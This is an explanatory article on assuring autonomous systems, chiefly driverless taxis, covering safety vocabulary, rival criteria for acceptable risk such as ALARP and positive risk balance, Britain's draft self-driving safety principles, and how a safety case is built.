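# Assurance for autonomous systems: safety, security, privacy, explicability, manageability and liability

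## Autonomous systems, assurance and its six properties

An autonomous system is a machine that makes and carries out decisions towards a goal without full, direct human control. Examples include driverless taxis, delivery drones, survey submarines, and some ships and factory robots. Assurance is confidence, justified by argument and evidence, that such a machine has a stated property in a stated context. Engineers have long sought assurance of the safety of aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. A machine that decides for itself also raises questions about security, privacy, explicability, manageability and liability.

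### Automatic and autonomous machines

A kettle that switches itself off when the water boils is automatic, but hardly anyone would call it autonomous. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *Body of Knowledge definitions*, a glossary from the University of York, defines "automatic" as able to operate independently of human control, and autonomy as "the capability to make decisions free from human control". All software makes decisions in a trivial sense, as the glossary acknowledges, since a program takes one branch or another. Autonomy here refers to decisions that a person might otherwise have taken and that require some understanding of the situation, such as telling a pedestrian from a lamp-post. The term "autonomous" fits best where the environment is open, there are very many options and it is often uncertain what the machine faces.

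Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity that funds engineering safety research, makes a similar distinction in its *Foresight review of robotics and autonomous systems* (2016), based on how each kind of system uses information. An automatic machine's sensors deliver exactly the data it needs for the next step of a fixed cycle, such as the water level in a dishwasher or the wheel speed in an anti-lock brake, and the machine does not interpret that data. An autonomous system senses its surroundings, has to interpret what it senses, and changes its decisions as those surroundings change.

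Neither distinction is sharp. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) start from a system that "can operate independently of human control", which is almost word for word the York definition of "automatic", and so they count London's Docklands Light Railway as autonomous. Its trains run under a signalling system, and physical barriers keep people off the tracks, so they meet few surprises. They argue that the harder cases are machines that work in complex, changing or partly hidden surroundings, with goals that people can only partly specify. One such goal is "Drive from York to London", where a human driver works out the details on the way and a driverless car has to do the same. *Assurance of artificial intelligence and autonomous systems*, from the British defence laboratory Dstl, has a narrower definition that requires components based on artificial intelligence.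 The label matters little for assurance, which is harder the more open the environment is and the more the machine has to decide for itself.

### The vocabulary, with a driverless taxi

A driverless taxi might carry passengers around a city centre at up to 30 miles an hour, day and night, but not in snow or thick fog. These limits form its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions, such as roads, speeds and weather, in which its designers intend it to work. The taxi continually repeats the cycle that McDermid and colleagues use to describe any autonomous system: it senses, understands, decides and acts. Cameras and laser sensors detect shapes, software labels one a pedestrian and predicts her path, planning software sets a lower speed, and the brakes slow the taxi.

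Suppose a woman comes out from behind a parked van at dusk and the software fails to detect her. The taxi is in a *hazard*, which the York glossary defines as a condition that can develop into an accident through a sequence of normal events and actions. If she waits at the kerb, there will be no accident. If she walks on and the taxi hits her, her injury is the *harm*. Habli (2025) recounts in *On the Meaning of AI Safety* that safety engineers traditionally used "harm" to mean physical injury, then included damage to property, and more recently psychological and environmental damage. Some writers on artificial intelligence extend it to discrimination or the invasion of privacy. Habli leaves open whether such wrongs fall under safety, but wants engineers to take systematic account of them either way.

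*Risk* is the severity of a harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that the taxi brakes too hard and bruises a passenger's knee once in 100,000 miles, and that it strikes a pedestrian once in 10 million miles. If engineers score the second harm as 1,000 times worse, its risk is ten times as great, although it is a hundred times rarer. This calculation is less objective than it looks. Habli points out that some of the uncertainties behind it, such as the quality of the training data or how people will use a system in practice, are hard to measure, and that a risk criterion, the rule that separates acceptable from unacceptable risk, is a social judgement.

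*Verification* and *validation* catch different mistakes. In the York glossary, verification evaluates whether a system complies with its specification, and validation evaluates whether the specification is correct. If the specification requires the taxi to stop for anyone on a marked crossing, verification checks that it does. Validation should reveal that people also cross where there are no markings. A taxi could pass every verification test and still hit the woman by the van. *Certification* is a formal declaration by an authorised body that a system meets stated requirements, so its value is limited by the quality of those requirements.

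The usual measure of how much of the driving a machine does is a scale that SAE International, an engineering standards body, first issued in 2014. The scale has six levels in its current edition, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which the International Organization for Standardization has marked for revision.

| Level | Name | Who drives while the feature is on | Who responds if it cannot continue |
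|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | The human driver | The human driver |
| 1 | Driver assistance | The human driver, with help on steering or speed | The human driver |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | The human driver, who supervises while the feature handles steering and speed | The human driver |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The system, within its ODD | A person who must take over on request |
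| 4 | High driving automation | The system, within its ODD | The system |
| 5 | Full driving automation | The system, wherever a person could drive | The system |

From Level 3 upwards, ISO/SAE use the term automated driving system (ADS), because the machine then performs the complete driving task. The taxi is at Level 4, so it needs no human fallback inside its ODD, but its designers promise nothing outside it. The levels describe how driving is divided between the human and the machine. They don't measure quality, so a bad Level 4 system can be more dangerous than a good Level 2 one.

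### What assurance adds to testing

The York glossary defines testing as evaluation through operation. Suppose the taxi's developers roll a dummy pedestrian into its path 1,000 times on a dry test track, and it stops every time. That result describes only those trials, but passengers and regulators want to know whether the taxi will stop for people in the city next winter.

Turning evidence into assurance requires a claim precise enough to be wrong, such as "within its operational design domain, the taxi strikes pedestrians less often than a stated rate". Thexclaim also needs a context that specifies the streets, light, weather and software version. Finally, there must be a reason to think that the evidence bears on the claim, such as an argument that the test dummies resemble real pedestrians in every respect that affects the sensors. This last part is often the weak one. Rouff and Watkins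 (2022) observe in *Assured Autonomy Survey* that several autonomous cars had accidents after millions of miles of testing. A safety case sets out the claims, arguments and evidence for safety in full.

*Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) gives as one of its main findings that assurance is "context-dependent and not once and for all". An assurance argument holds only for the environment, the assumptions and the kinds of fault and attack that its makers considered. If the taxi company expands into a neighbouring town with trams, the car is the same and the old test results remain true, but some of the confidence is lost because nobody has given a reason to think that the software can handle trams. A software update can also reduce confidence, even if the car stays on the same streets.

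Assurance also includes stating how much confidence there is, even if it is not enough. The York glossary defines an assurance deficit as a specific gap in knowledge that leaves such doubt. The taxi's developers would have one if their data included almost no wheelchair users at night.

### Six properties of different kinds

Habli defines *safety* as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, while the York glossary defines it as the degree of freedom from risk. The York definition allows a comparison between two taxis, but a regulator who has to say yes or no needs the threshold in Habli's definition.

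Topcu and colleagues define *security* as the ability of a system to behave as designed even under attack. A badly designed taxi that still drives as designed during an attack is secure by this definition, so security does not guarantee safety. Habli distinguishes safety from security by intent. If a taxi hits someone because mud hid a stop sign, the collision is an accident, but it is a security event if somebody altered the sign to fool the software.

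Topcu and colleagues acknowledge that *privacy* has no universally accepted definition. Their working definition is the right of individuals to control where their data are used. The taxi films its passengers, who may have agreed to terms of service, but it also films people on the pavement without their agreement.

*Explicability* is the degree to which people can understand a system's behaviour and establish who is accountable for it. It is broader than explainability, the technical production of explanations, because a correct explanation of why the network missed the woman by the van may not establish who should have prevented it. *Manageability* is the degree to which responsible people can monitor, stop, assist, restrict, update and withdraw a system in service. A taxi fleet is partly manageable if its control room can keep every taxi out of a flooded street within a minute. *Liability*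 is the legal allocation of responsibility for harm, which determines who must answer for it and who pays.

The six properties cannot all be measured on one scale. Safety is a limit on harm, and injuries per mile give a rough measure of it. Security has no such rate because attackers adapt, so last year's count may be a poor guide to next year's attacks. Privacy is fundamentally a right. Explicability depends on who is asking, since an engineer with the logs and the family of an injured pedestrian need different explanations. Manageability is a property of the operating company as much as of the car. Liability depends least on the machine. When an autonomous taxi crosses a border, its safety may not change at all, but the party who pays for a crash does. Vehicle tests cannot establish who that party is, so the evidence has to come from statutes, contracts, insurance policies and records.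 A developer can provide assurance that an identifiable party will answer for the harm and be able to pay.

The properties can also conflict. Topcu and colleagues give the example of cars that share data with other vehicles, which may make roads safer but reduce privacy.

### Why older methods strain

Established safety engineering works best in a closed space. Lloyd's Register Foundation gives the example of a robot that welds car bodies behind barriers and interlocks. Engineers can list what may go wrong because the machine and its workspace are bounded. A city is not bounded in this way, and the Foundation argues that in unstructured environments nobody can, by definition, identify every critical condition in advance. It adds that some known conditions, such as a near-collision with a person, are hard to reproduce for repeated tests. McDermid and colleagues respond by searching for hazards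 scenario by scenario, which is realistic but leaves open whether the scenarios are sufficient.

Learned components cause a different problem. Conventional verification compares a system with its specification, and no adequate specification exists for "recognise a pedestrian". Developers instead supply examples, from which a neural network learns a rule that nobody wrote down. Habli calls the gap between what people intend and what they specify "under-specificity", and adds that the resulting model is opaque, which makes it hard to trace an error to its cause. Engineers may be able to prove properties of the taxi's braking controller mathematically, but Topcu and colleagues expect only statistical results for its perception network. If the system keeps learning in service, the system on the road is no longer the one that engineers tested. As a remedy, the Foundation considered switching learning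 off before testing and leaving it off. That gives up some of the benefit of learning and doesn't help with situations the frozen system has never encountered.

Assurance is also harder without a human operator. Topcu and colleagues note that certifiers of aircraft and nuclear plants could rely on a tightly restricted environment and on humans to handle exceptions. A 2020 post on the blog of the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, the York programme's successor, likewise calls the driver's part in vehicle control fundamental to the car industry's model of functional safety. The industry's main functional-safety standard, ISO 26262, rates a hazardous event partly by how easily the driver could avert the harm, but the taxi has no driver. The Foundation concluded that even skilled operators cannot safely take control without warning, so recalling a human at the last second is a poor substitute.

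Researchers differ in emphasis on how much of the old practice survives. Topcu and colleagues called for "a major re-think", while McDermid and colleagues hold that the established principles, such as searching for single points of failure, still stand but that engineers need to supplement the methods. The second view seems to describe the taxi better, because its brakes and wiring need all the traditional analysis and its perception needs further methods. Even then, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, expect some uncertainty to remain because the system and its surroundings are complex.

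### How the field took shape

Much of this vocabulary comes from a few institutions. For its 2016 review, Lloyd's Register Foundation gathered engineers, lawyers, social scientists and officials in London for two days and consulted others online. Most of the recommendations concerned assurance, where the Foundation saw a gap left by other funders. It then committed £10 million, and the University of York £2 million, to the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, led by John McDermid, a specialist in software safety (University of York, 2017). The programme ran from 2018 to 2023. According to the University of York's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme*, the programme funded 26 demonstrator projects and published 169 peer-reviewed papers. It also produced free guidance on assuring machine-learning components and, later, whole autonomous systems.

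The Computing Community Consortium, a US body that brings computing researchers together to set research agendas, held three workshops beginning in October 2019. They led to the report by Topcu and colleagues, which widened the subject beyond safety to include security, privacy, ethics and law. The report proposed replacing the sequence "design, verify, and deploy" with provisional verification and repeated checks of the assumptions once a system is in use.

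York's current body, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, opened in 2024, again with the Foundation as partner. The University of York's *£10 million pound Centre dedicated to safety assurance of AI and autonomy* (2024) lists the Centre's research priorities as assurance after deployment, human-centred autonomy and informed governance. The Centre focuses on shipping, health and social care, and road vehicles, and publishes guidance that anyone may use. Its *Safe autonomous driving moves a step closer thanks to new ARIA funding* (2025) describes a £460,000 grant, won that year, to study in simulation how developers could safely use frontier AI models inside an automated driving system. In the University of York's job advertisement *Research Associate/Research Fellow in Safe AI Systems* (2026), a key focus is how developers write and review safety cases throughout a system's life.

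## How much risk is acceptable and who decides

Even a well-engineered driverless taxi will sometimes hurt people. The British government says in its consultation on safety principles for self-driving vehicles, *Automated vehicles* (Department for Transport, 2026), that it would be unrealistic to expect no collisions. Somebody therefore has to decide how many collisions are acceptable, and of which kinds. Engineers, regulators and courts have at least seven rules for this decision, most of them older than driverless cars. The same taxi can satisfy one rule and fail another because the rules compare its risk with different things, such as the cost of reducing that risk, the safety record of an existing system or the conduct of a good driver.

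### Rules from mines, railways and aircraft

British law requires employers to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable. Engineers describe a risk that meets this duty as *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when part of an underground road collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. As a formula, the employer must adopt a measure unless

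cost of the measure > *k* × value of the harm it prevents,

where *k* is greater than 1. The judgment gives *k* no fixed value. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, puts limits on either side of the test. It normally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as intolerable whatever the cost of reducing it, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

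French railway engineers instead compare a new system with an equivalent one already in service. Under the principle of *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good", the new system may present no more total risk than the existing one. Because only the total counts, a designer can accept a slightly less safe door in exchange for a much safer brake. The rule can't be applied to a machine that has no predecessor.

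*Minimum endogenous mortality*, a German rule, compares a new system with the background death rate. It starts from the age group least likely to die, children of about 5 to 15, whose death rate is given in the European railway standard EN 50126 as 2 × 10⁻⁴ per person per year. Under the rule, no single technical system should raise that rate noticeably. The usual reading allows each system a twentieth of it, or 10⁻⁵ deaths per person per year. Unlike the French rule, this one limits the risk to each person, so a low risk to most people cannot offset a high risk to a few.

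Aviation regulators set numerical limits on risk directly. A failure that would destroy an airliner must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Regulators based that figure on a rough calculation. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators divided the resulting rate of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour among an assumed 100 possible catastrophic failures, which left 10⁻⁹ for each.

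For drones, the main concern is people on the ground. The Specific Operations Risk Assessment, a method from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, has a target of no more than one death on the ground per million flight hours. Expected deaths per flight hour equal the rate at which the operator loses control, times the number of people in the crash area, times the chance that the impact kills each of them. An operator can therefore fly a less reliable drone over an empty moor than over a town.

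The European Union has suggested a similar figure for road vehicles. Its 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires manufacturers to document that their systems are free of unreasonable safety risks, and an annex gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative figure. At an average speed of 50 kilometres an hour, this would be two deaths per billion kilometres.

### Rules for cars

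The most popular rule among robotaxi companies is *positive risk balance*, which requires automated driving to cause less harm in total than human driving. It comes from a 2017 report by an ethics commission that the German transport ministry appointed. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that the industry usually singles out this rule, although the report contained other constraints, including a ban on selecting crash victims by personal characteristics. They add that Waymo and Cruise both made positive risk balance the main criterion in their public statements about safety.

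The balance depends heavily on which harms are counted and how the car is compared with human drivers. Companies typically count deaths. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) recommends also counting injuries, checking whether the car puts pedestrians or cyclists at greater risk, and comparing it with human drivers in the same operational design domain rather than with a national average. A robotaxi that keeps to slow city streets could have a lower death rate than the national average, which includes fast rural roads, even if it drove no better than the people around it.

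The car industry's standard definition of safety is the *absence of unreasonable risk*. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard, defines an unreasonable risk as one that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", and sets no numerical limit. According to Koopman and Widen, manufacturers in practice list hazards, analyse the risk of each and reduce it until no single hazard presents an unreasonable risk. Nothing explicitly requires them to add these risks together. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, does cover total risk, but it lets whoever writes the safety case define how much is acceptable.

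Regulators also disagree about when a fault in service becomes unreasonable. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal on United Nations guidance from the engineering body SAE, argues that a degraded capability should count only if an analysis of its frequency and severity shows an unreasonable risk within the declared operational design domain. That wording would make the definition more precise, but it is circular because the analyst still needs to know what level of risk is unreasonable.

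### The competent and careful driver

According to UN News (2026), new United Nations regulations on automated driving require a manufacturer to demonstrate that its system poses no unreasonable risk, and the system must match or exceed a competent human driver. The regulation's phrase is "a competent and careful human driver", and British law uses the same two adjectives.

It is hard to measure a machine against such a driver, even though most people can picture one. No country keeps separate crash statistics for careful drivers, and careful people have lapses. A benchmark based on a real person's lifetime of driving would include those lapses, while one based on somebody who drives carefully at every moment would come close to a driver who never causes a crash. The phrase also does not specify whether to compare results, such as deaths per billion miles, or conduct in a particular situation.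 The Department for Transport summarised responses to a 2025 call for evidence in a companion paper, also called *Automated vehicles* (2026). A few respondents added that English and Scottish case law offers no absolute standard of careless or dangerous driving from which to derive a definition of careful driving.

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's draft *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes the competent and careful driver as a general concept that can be read in more than one way. It asks each manufacturer to explain how it applies the concept, with allowance for national differences. It gives a reference-driver approach and a behaviour-based approach as examples, lets manufacturers combine them, and presumes neither to be better. The UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a proposal dated 31 May, also names both approaches.

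A reference-driver test compares an automated system with a simulated human driver in the same situations. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, contains two such driver models for motorway conflicts. In the simpler model, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise that another car is cutting in and a further 0.75 seconds to begin braking, then brakes hard. The automated system must avoid any crash that this driver would have avoided. The test gives reproducible results, but they are a useful standard only if the model resembles a competent and careful driver.

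Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, checked this by running both models through 38 real near-crashes in which another car had cut in. The human drivers had avoided a collision every time, but one model generally braked later than they had and crashed in three cases. The other generally braked much earlier than the humans. So one official benchmark was less competent than ordinary drivers in these events, and the other was probably too cautious. Using near-crashes makes the human record look good, because they are by definition events without a collision, but a benchmark model should still avoid crashes that ordinary drivers avoided.

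In a behaviour-based test, assessors check whether the vehicle anticipates hazards, gives cyclists room and adapts to rain, much as a driving examiner would. The British driving-test agency and vehicle approval authority have written a set of behavioural competencies for automated vehicles on this model. The Department for Transport reports that the Dutch authority, RDW, is considering the more demanding benchmark of a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Assessors can carry out such tests before a fleet has driven many miles. However, driving examiners take for granted abilities that every human candidate has, such as knowing that there is a person under the car.

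The reference-driver test and an examiner's judgement can give opposite answers. Suppose the taxi is passing a parked van at dusk, within the speed limit, when a woman steps out ten metres ahead. A simulated driver with a human reaction time could not stop either, so the taxi passes the reference-driver test. An examiner might say that a careful driver would already have slowed down beside the van. UNECE's vehicle-automation working party has not yet settled the text. According to the *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), it sent the draft for discussion in November 2026, with possible adoption in March 2027.

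### Britain's draft principles

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the Secretary of State for Transport to prepare a Statement of Safety Principles. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. The Department for Transport published a draft on 17 June 2026 that sets the minimum level of safety at that of careful and competent drivers.

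Most of its ten principles concern conduct: obeying traffic law, keeping control, responding to hazards, adapting to conditions, behaving predictably, and interacting safely with vulnerable road users and the emergency services. Another requires the vehicle to stay within its design limits. The remaining two affect the risk criterion more directly. Under Principle 6, vehicles should improve road safety "for all" and avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. Under Principle 10, comparisons with human drivers should use data from similar places and from British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. This removes much of the doubt about which humans the phrase refers to.

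The draft contains no numerical target. The Department argues that early fleets will be too small to give statistically significant results, that collision figures arrive too late to inform an authorisation, and that problems with some police forces' data make local comparisons unreliable. It assumes that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will collectively be as safe as those drivers. This assumption needs evidence, because a machine can pass every behavioural test and still fail in rare ways that no human driver would. The Secretary of State's annual report on the fleet's performance would be the first chance to check it.

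Consultees have disagreed for years about the "competent and careful" standard. When the previous government proposed it in 2022, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. The 2025 call for evidence drew 80 responses. The Department for Transport reports that some respondents called the standard too low, because it seemed to accept the current number of road deaths and because machines don't get distracted. Others thought it was already more demanding than average driving, and industry respondents objected that nobody had defined a higher standard that could be measured.

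The consultation on the draft Statement closed on 9 September 2026, according to the Department for Transport's *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). ITS UK, a transport-technology association, supported the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) but asked for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. The Statement was still a draft in early December.

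### Twelve deaths or eight

An invented example shows how far the rules diverge. Suppose that in one year human drivers cover a billion miles in a city and kill 9 occupants of their cars and 3 pedestrians. An automated fleet covers the same mileage and kills 3 occupants and 5 pedestrians. Total deaths fall by a third, from 12 to 8, but pedestrian deaths rise by two-thirds. Assume these are true long-run rates, the fleet carries 100,000 regular passengers, and a million people walk in the city. The cars average 25 miles an hour, so they drive for 40 million hours.

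| Criterion | Calculation | Result for the automated fleet |
|---|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable | Compare the cost and benefit of each further measure | Death counts alone cannot decide |
| At least as good as the existing system | 8 deaths against 12 | Passes |
| Minimum endogenous mortality (limit 10⁻⁵ per person per year) | Occupants 3 × 10⁻⁵, pedestrians 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Fails for occupants, passes for pedestrians |
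| Positive risk balance | 8 deaths against 12 | Passes, unless every group must benefit |
| EU indicative figure (10⁻⁷ deaths per hour) | 8 ÷ 40 million = 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Fails |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | Judge each hazard | Depends on why the pedestrians died |
| Competent and careful driver | Compare with unimpaired, attentive, law-abiding drivers | Depends on who caused the 12 deaths |

The fleet fails the German railway rule because of the risk to occupants, even though automation has made them three times safer and human driving would fail by a wider margin. The risk to pedestrians is acceptable under the rule, although automation has increased it. The rule limits the level of each person's risk, regardless of whether automation raised or lowered it.

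Under ALARP, the company has to show what else it could do to reduce risk. Suppose a better night sensor would cost £5 million a year and prevent two of the five pedestrian deaths, and the government values each prevented death at £2 million. The sensor would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, since its cost exceeds the £4 million benefit. ALARP would still require the company to fit it, because the cost is only slightly greater than the benefit. This holds even though the fleet already kills fewer people than human drivers do.

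Whether a risk is unreasonable depends more on the pattern of harm than on the total. Five unrelated pedestrian deaths involving a fleet of autonomous vehicles might be tolerable. But if four of the five victims were wearing dark coats on unlit crossings, the fleet has an identifiable hazard that the company can reduce, and engineers following ISO 26262 would struggle to call that risk reasonable.

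The careful-driver standard could also reverse the result. Suppose drunk, distracted or speeding drivers covered a tenth of the miles and were responsible for six of the 12 deaths caused by human drivers. The other human drivers then caused six deaths in 900 million miles, or about 6.7 per billion. The automated fleet, at eight per billion, would be safer than the average human driver but less safe than the careful one. It would meet the second aim of the British Act but not the first. It would probably also breach principle 6, although the draft sets no threshold for a disproportionate increase.

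### The case against adding up, and the cost of waiting

Koopman and Widen argue that a lower net risk is not enough to make an automated vehicle acceptable. One of their reasons is that risk can be transferred from one group to another. In the invented fleet, six occupants survive but two more pedestrians die, and the pedestrians never asked for the service. Another reason is negligence. They describe a robotaxi that struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of the person and then dragged them while pulling over. A good overall record would not make that manoeuvre acceptable. American regulators already judge specific behaviours separately from a vehicle's overall record. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration secured a recall of a driving system that rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour, and Koopman and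 Widen note that the agency has not historically weighed net risk in such decisions.

Some of Koopman and Widen's other examples give good reasons to count more kinds of harm, which a net-risk test could do. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work, 11 of them in or near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. None definitively injured anyone, so a count of crash deaths would miss them. Robotaxis might also draw passengers away from buses and trains, which are far safer than cars. Risk transfer and negligence are harder to include in a net-risk test, because adding more harms to the total does not show who suffers them or whether somebody should have prevented them. The examples show that these harms occur, but not how often, and Koopman and Widen acknowledge that human drivers make the same mistakes.

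The usual objection to a strict rule is that more people die while society waits. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation modelled this choice for American roads in their 2017 study *The Enemy of Good*. They compared introducing automated cars that are 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until the cars are 75% or 90% safer. Early introduction saved more lives in nearly all of their scenarios, and in some the difference reached hundreds of thousands over several decades. The result assumes that the cars keep improving once they are in service. The Department for Transport similarly warns that a standard above "careful and competent" would delay deployment and its safety benefits.

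In the invented city, each year of delay leads to a net four additional deaths. If engineers need three months to correct the night-time fault, holding the fleet back for that time leads to one additional death overall, with 1.5 more among occupants and 0.5 fewer among pedestrians. Releasing the fleet immediately and correcting the fault in service therefore saves more people, provided that the company does correct it. But this calculation depends on treating lives in the two groups as interchangeable, which Koopman and Widen dispute. A regulator could instead permit the service at once but exclude unlit crossings until the fault is corrected. That would keep most of the benefit to occupants without putting pedestrians at greater risk. The conflict may also be milder in practice, since the Department cites Waymo research reporting 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers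 would have had.

### Who proposes, sets, applies and bears the risk

Developers usually propose the criterion for acceptable risk. They choose which human drivers to compare their systems with and, under UL 4600, define "safe" in their own safety case. Standards bodies supply definitions and methods, but a definition that relies on "valid societal moral concepts" leaves the hardest part of the decision to society.

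In Britain, Parliament set the two aims and left the detailed standard to the Secretary of State, following advice from the Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland, the official law-reform bodies. The Commissions had asked consultees whether automated vehicles should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes a crash, or safer overall than the average driver. Consultees all agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. The Commissions then recommended that the Secretary of State publish a standard. This makes sense, because more engineering data would not have resolved the disagreement. The Secretary of State also authorises vehicles, and so both sets the standard and decides which vehicles meet it.

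Local authorities have a narrower say. A company that wants to run a taxi-like service needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) lists criteria for consent that include road danger, congestion, accessibility and interaction with the emergency services. A fleet could meet the national safety standard and still do badly on several of these criteria.

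Courts apply their own standards of fault after someone has been harmed, and a judgment in one case can become the rule for a whole country, as happened with *Edwards*. Insurers price risk without declaring it acceptable, but where insurance is compulsory, an insurer can keep a fleet off the road by refusing to cover it. Respondents to the 2025 call for evidence wanted the principles to give insurers clear definitions of acceptable risk, which suggests that insurers would rather apply an existing threshold than set their own.

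Passengers get a ride in return for their share of the risk, while pedestrians and cyclists bear risk without choosing it and have less influence over the rules. Of the 65 organisations that answered the call for evidence, 11 were safety and road-user groups, nine were insurers and seven were technology developers or vehicle manufacturers. None were disability groups or local representative groups, and only 15 individuals replied.

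### What people say they would tolerate

Surveys reach people who don't answer government consultations. For their 2019 article *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu asked 499 people in China whether they would accept various frequencies of traffic deaths. Some respondents judged human-driven vehicles and others judged self-driving ones. Self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe to be accepted at the same rate. Half of the respondents wanted a risk about a hundred times lower than the current one. In the invented city, a fleet that killed eight people a year would fail both standards, since being four times as safe would mean at most three deaths a year instead of 12, and being a hundred times as safe would mean about one death every eight years.

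In three studies with 4,566 participants, published in 2021 as *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan found similarly high safety demands for self-driving cars. They traced these demands partly to distrust of algorithms and partly to people's belief that they drive better than average. People who think they are excellent drivers see little benefit in a car that is only safer than a typical driver.

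Discussion may soften such views. Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues held six workshops at three locations for the Department for Transport to study public attitudes to the "careful and competent" standard. Participants moderately supported the standard, and accepted it more readily once they understood that it required better than average driving. They tended to describe good driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, rather than statistics. Six workshops cannot represent a national population, but they suggest that people's answers depend on how the organisers explain the question.

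The level of risk that people say they would tolerate is a weak basis for a legal threshold. Someone who asks for a hundredfold improvement in a questionnaire has not had to consider the deaths that might occur while engineers work towards it. Shariff and colleagues asked about adoption, so their participants answered as possible users of the cars, and a pedestrian might answer differently. Even a representative majority cannot consent on behalf of the people to whom it transfers a risk. A minister can use surveys to learn whether the public is likely to accept a standard and which harms people resent most. A regulator must also be able to check a legal threshold with the evidence available when a company applies, and a small fleet would need many years to demonstrate a hundredfold reduction in deaths.

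## How a safety case argues that a machine is safe

The developer has to show that the machine meets the chosen risk criterion, usually with a safety case, which is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. The argument is needed because test reports alone leave readers to work out why the results show that the system is safe. Safety engineers began to demand an explicit argument in the 1970s, as Bloomfield and Rushby recount in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), and began to organise it around claims in the 1990s.

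Engineers usually draw the argument as a tree. They divide the top claim into subclaims, then divide those again until each one is small enough for evidence to support it directly. Many use Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols that includes ones for context and assumptions.

York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments*, or SACE (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), gives the most detailed public instructions for a whole autonomous system. It divides safety assurance into eight stages that run alongside the design. The current version, 1.1, dates from July 2026 and mainly revises the verification stage. SACE covers one machine at a time, and only until it enters service. It also takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given, so it cannot settle the disagreements over acceptable risk.

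### From a street to a hazard

The developer first defines the machine's use and its operational design domain (ODD), which needs the right level of detail. Hawkins and colleagues warn that an office robot's domain should not simply list "walls", because a laser sensor may fail to detect a translucent one. For the taxi, "pedestrian" is similarly too broad, because it does not distinguish someone in a pale jacket from someone in a dark coat. But too much detail soon produces too many combinations to analyse.

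Next, engineers look for hazards. In SACE, a hazardous scenario combines what the machine is doing, the state of its surroundings and the decision it makes. For example, the taxi is driving along an unlit street, a pedestrian is crossing ahead, and the taxi keeps its speed. To find such scenarios, engineers take each decision and compare what is really there with what the machine detects. The taxi may detect the pedestrian and still make a bad decision, or it may fail to detect her. If it detects a pedestrian who does not exist, it may brake suddenly and cause a rear-end collision. Engineers then work in the other direction, from each possible component failure or misclassified object to the harm that could follow.

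The same collision can have different causes that need different remedies. A component may fail, for example when the laser sensor loses power, and a second power supply may solve that. But the taxi may also hit the pedestrian while every component works as specified, because the network never learned to pick out a dark coat against dark tarmac. A second identical camera would not help. Car engineers call this problem the *safety of the intended functionality* and have a standard for it, ISO 21448, separate from ISO 26262, which covers component failures. Finally, somebody may attack the taxi, perhaps by shining a laser into its camera.

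### From a hazard to a requirement

Each hazard leads to at least one safety requirement. Some invented figures show how. At its top speed of 30 miles an hour the taxi covers 13.4 metres a second. If it takes half a second to react and can brake at 5 metres per second squared on a wet road, its stopping distance is

13.4 × 0.5 + 13.4² ÷ (2 × 5) ≈ 25 metres.

The engineers therefore write: "While driving on an unlit street, when a person is in or entering its path, the taxi shall recognise that person at least 40 metres ahead and stop in time." SACE recommends fixed sentence patterns such as this to prevent ambiguity. At ten frames a second, the extra 15 metres give the software about 11 camera frames to reach a decision.

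This does not protect a woman who steps out from behind a van ten metres ahead. Another requirement limits the taxi to 15 miles an hour beside parked vehicles. It can stop from that speed in about 8 metres if it immediately recognises a person that close, and the safety case must also demonstrate this recognition.

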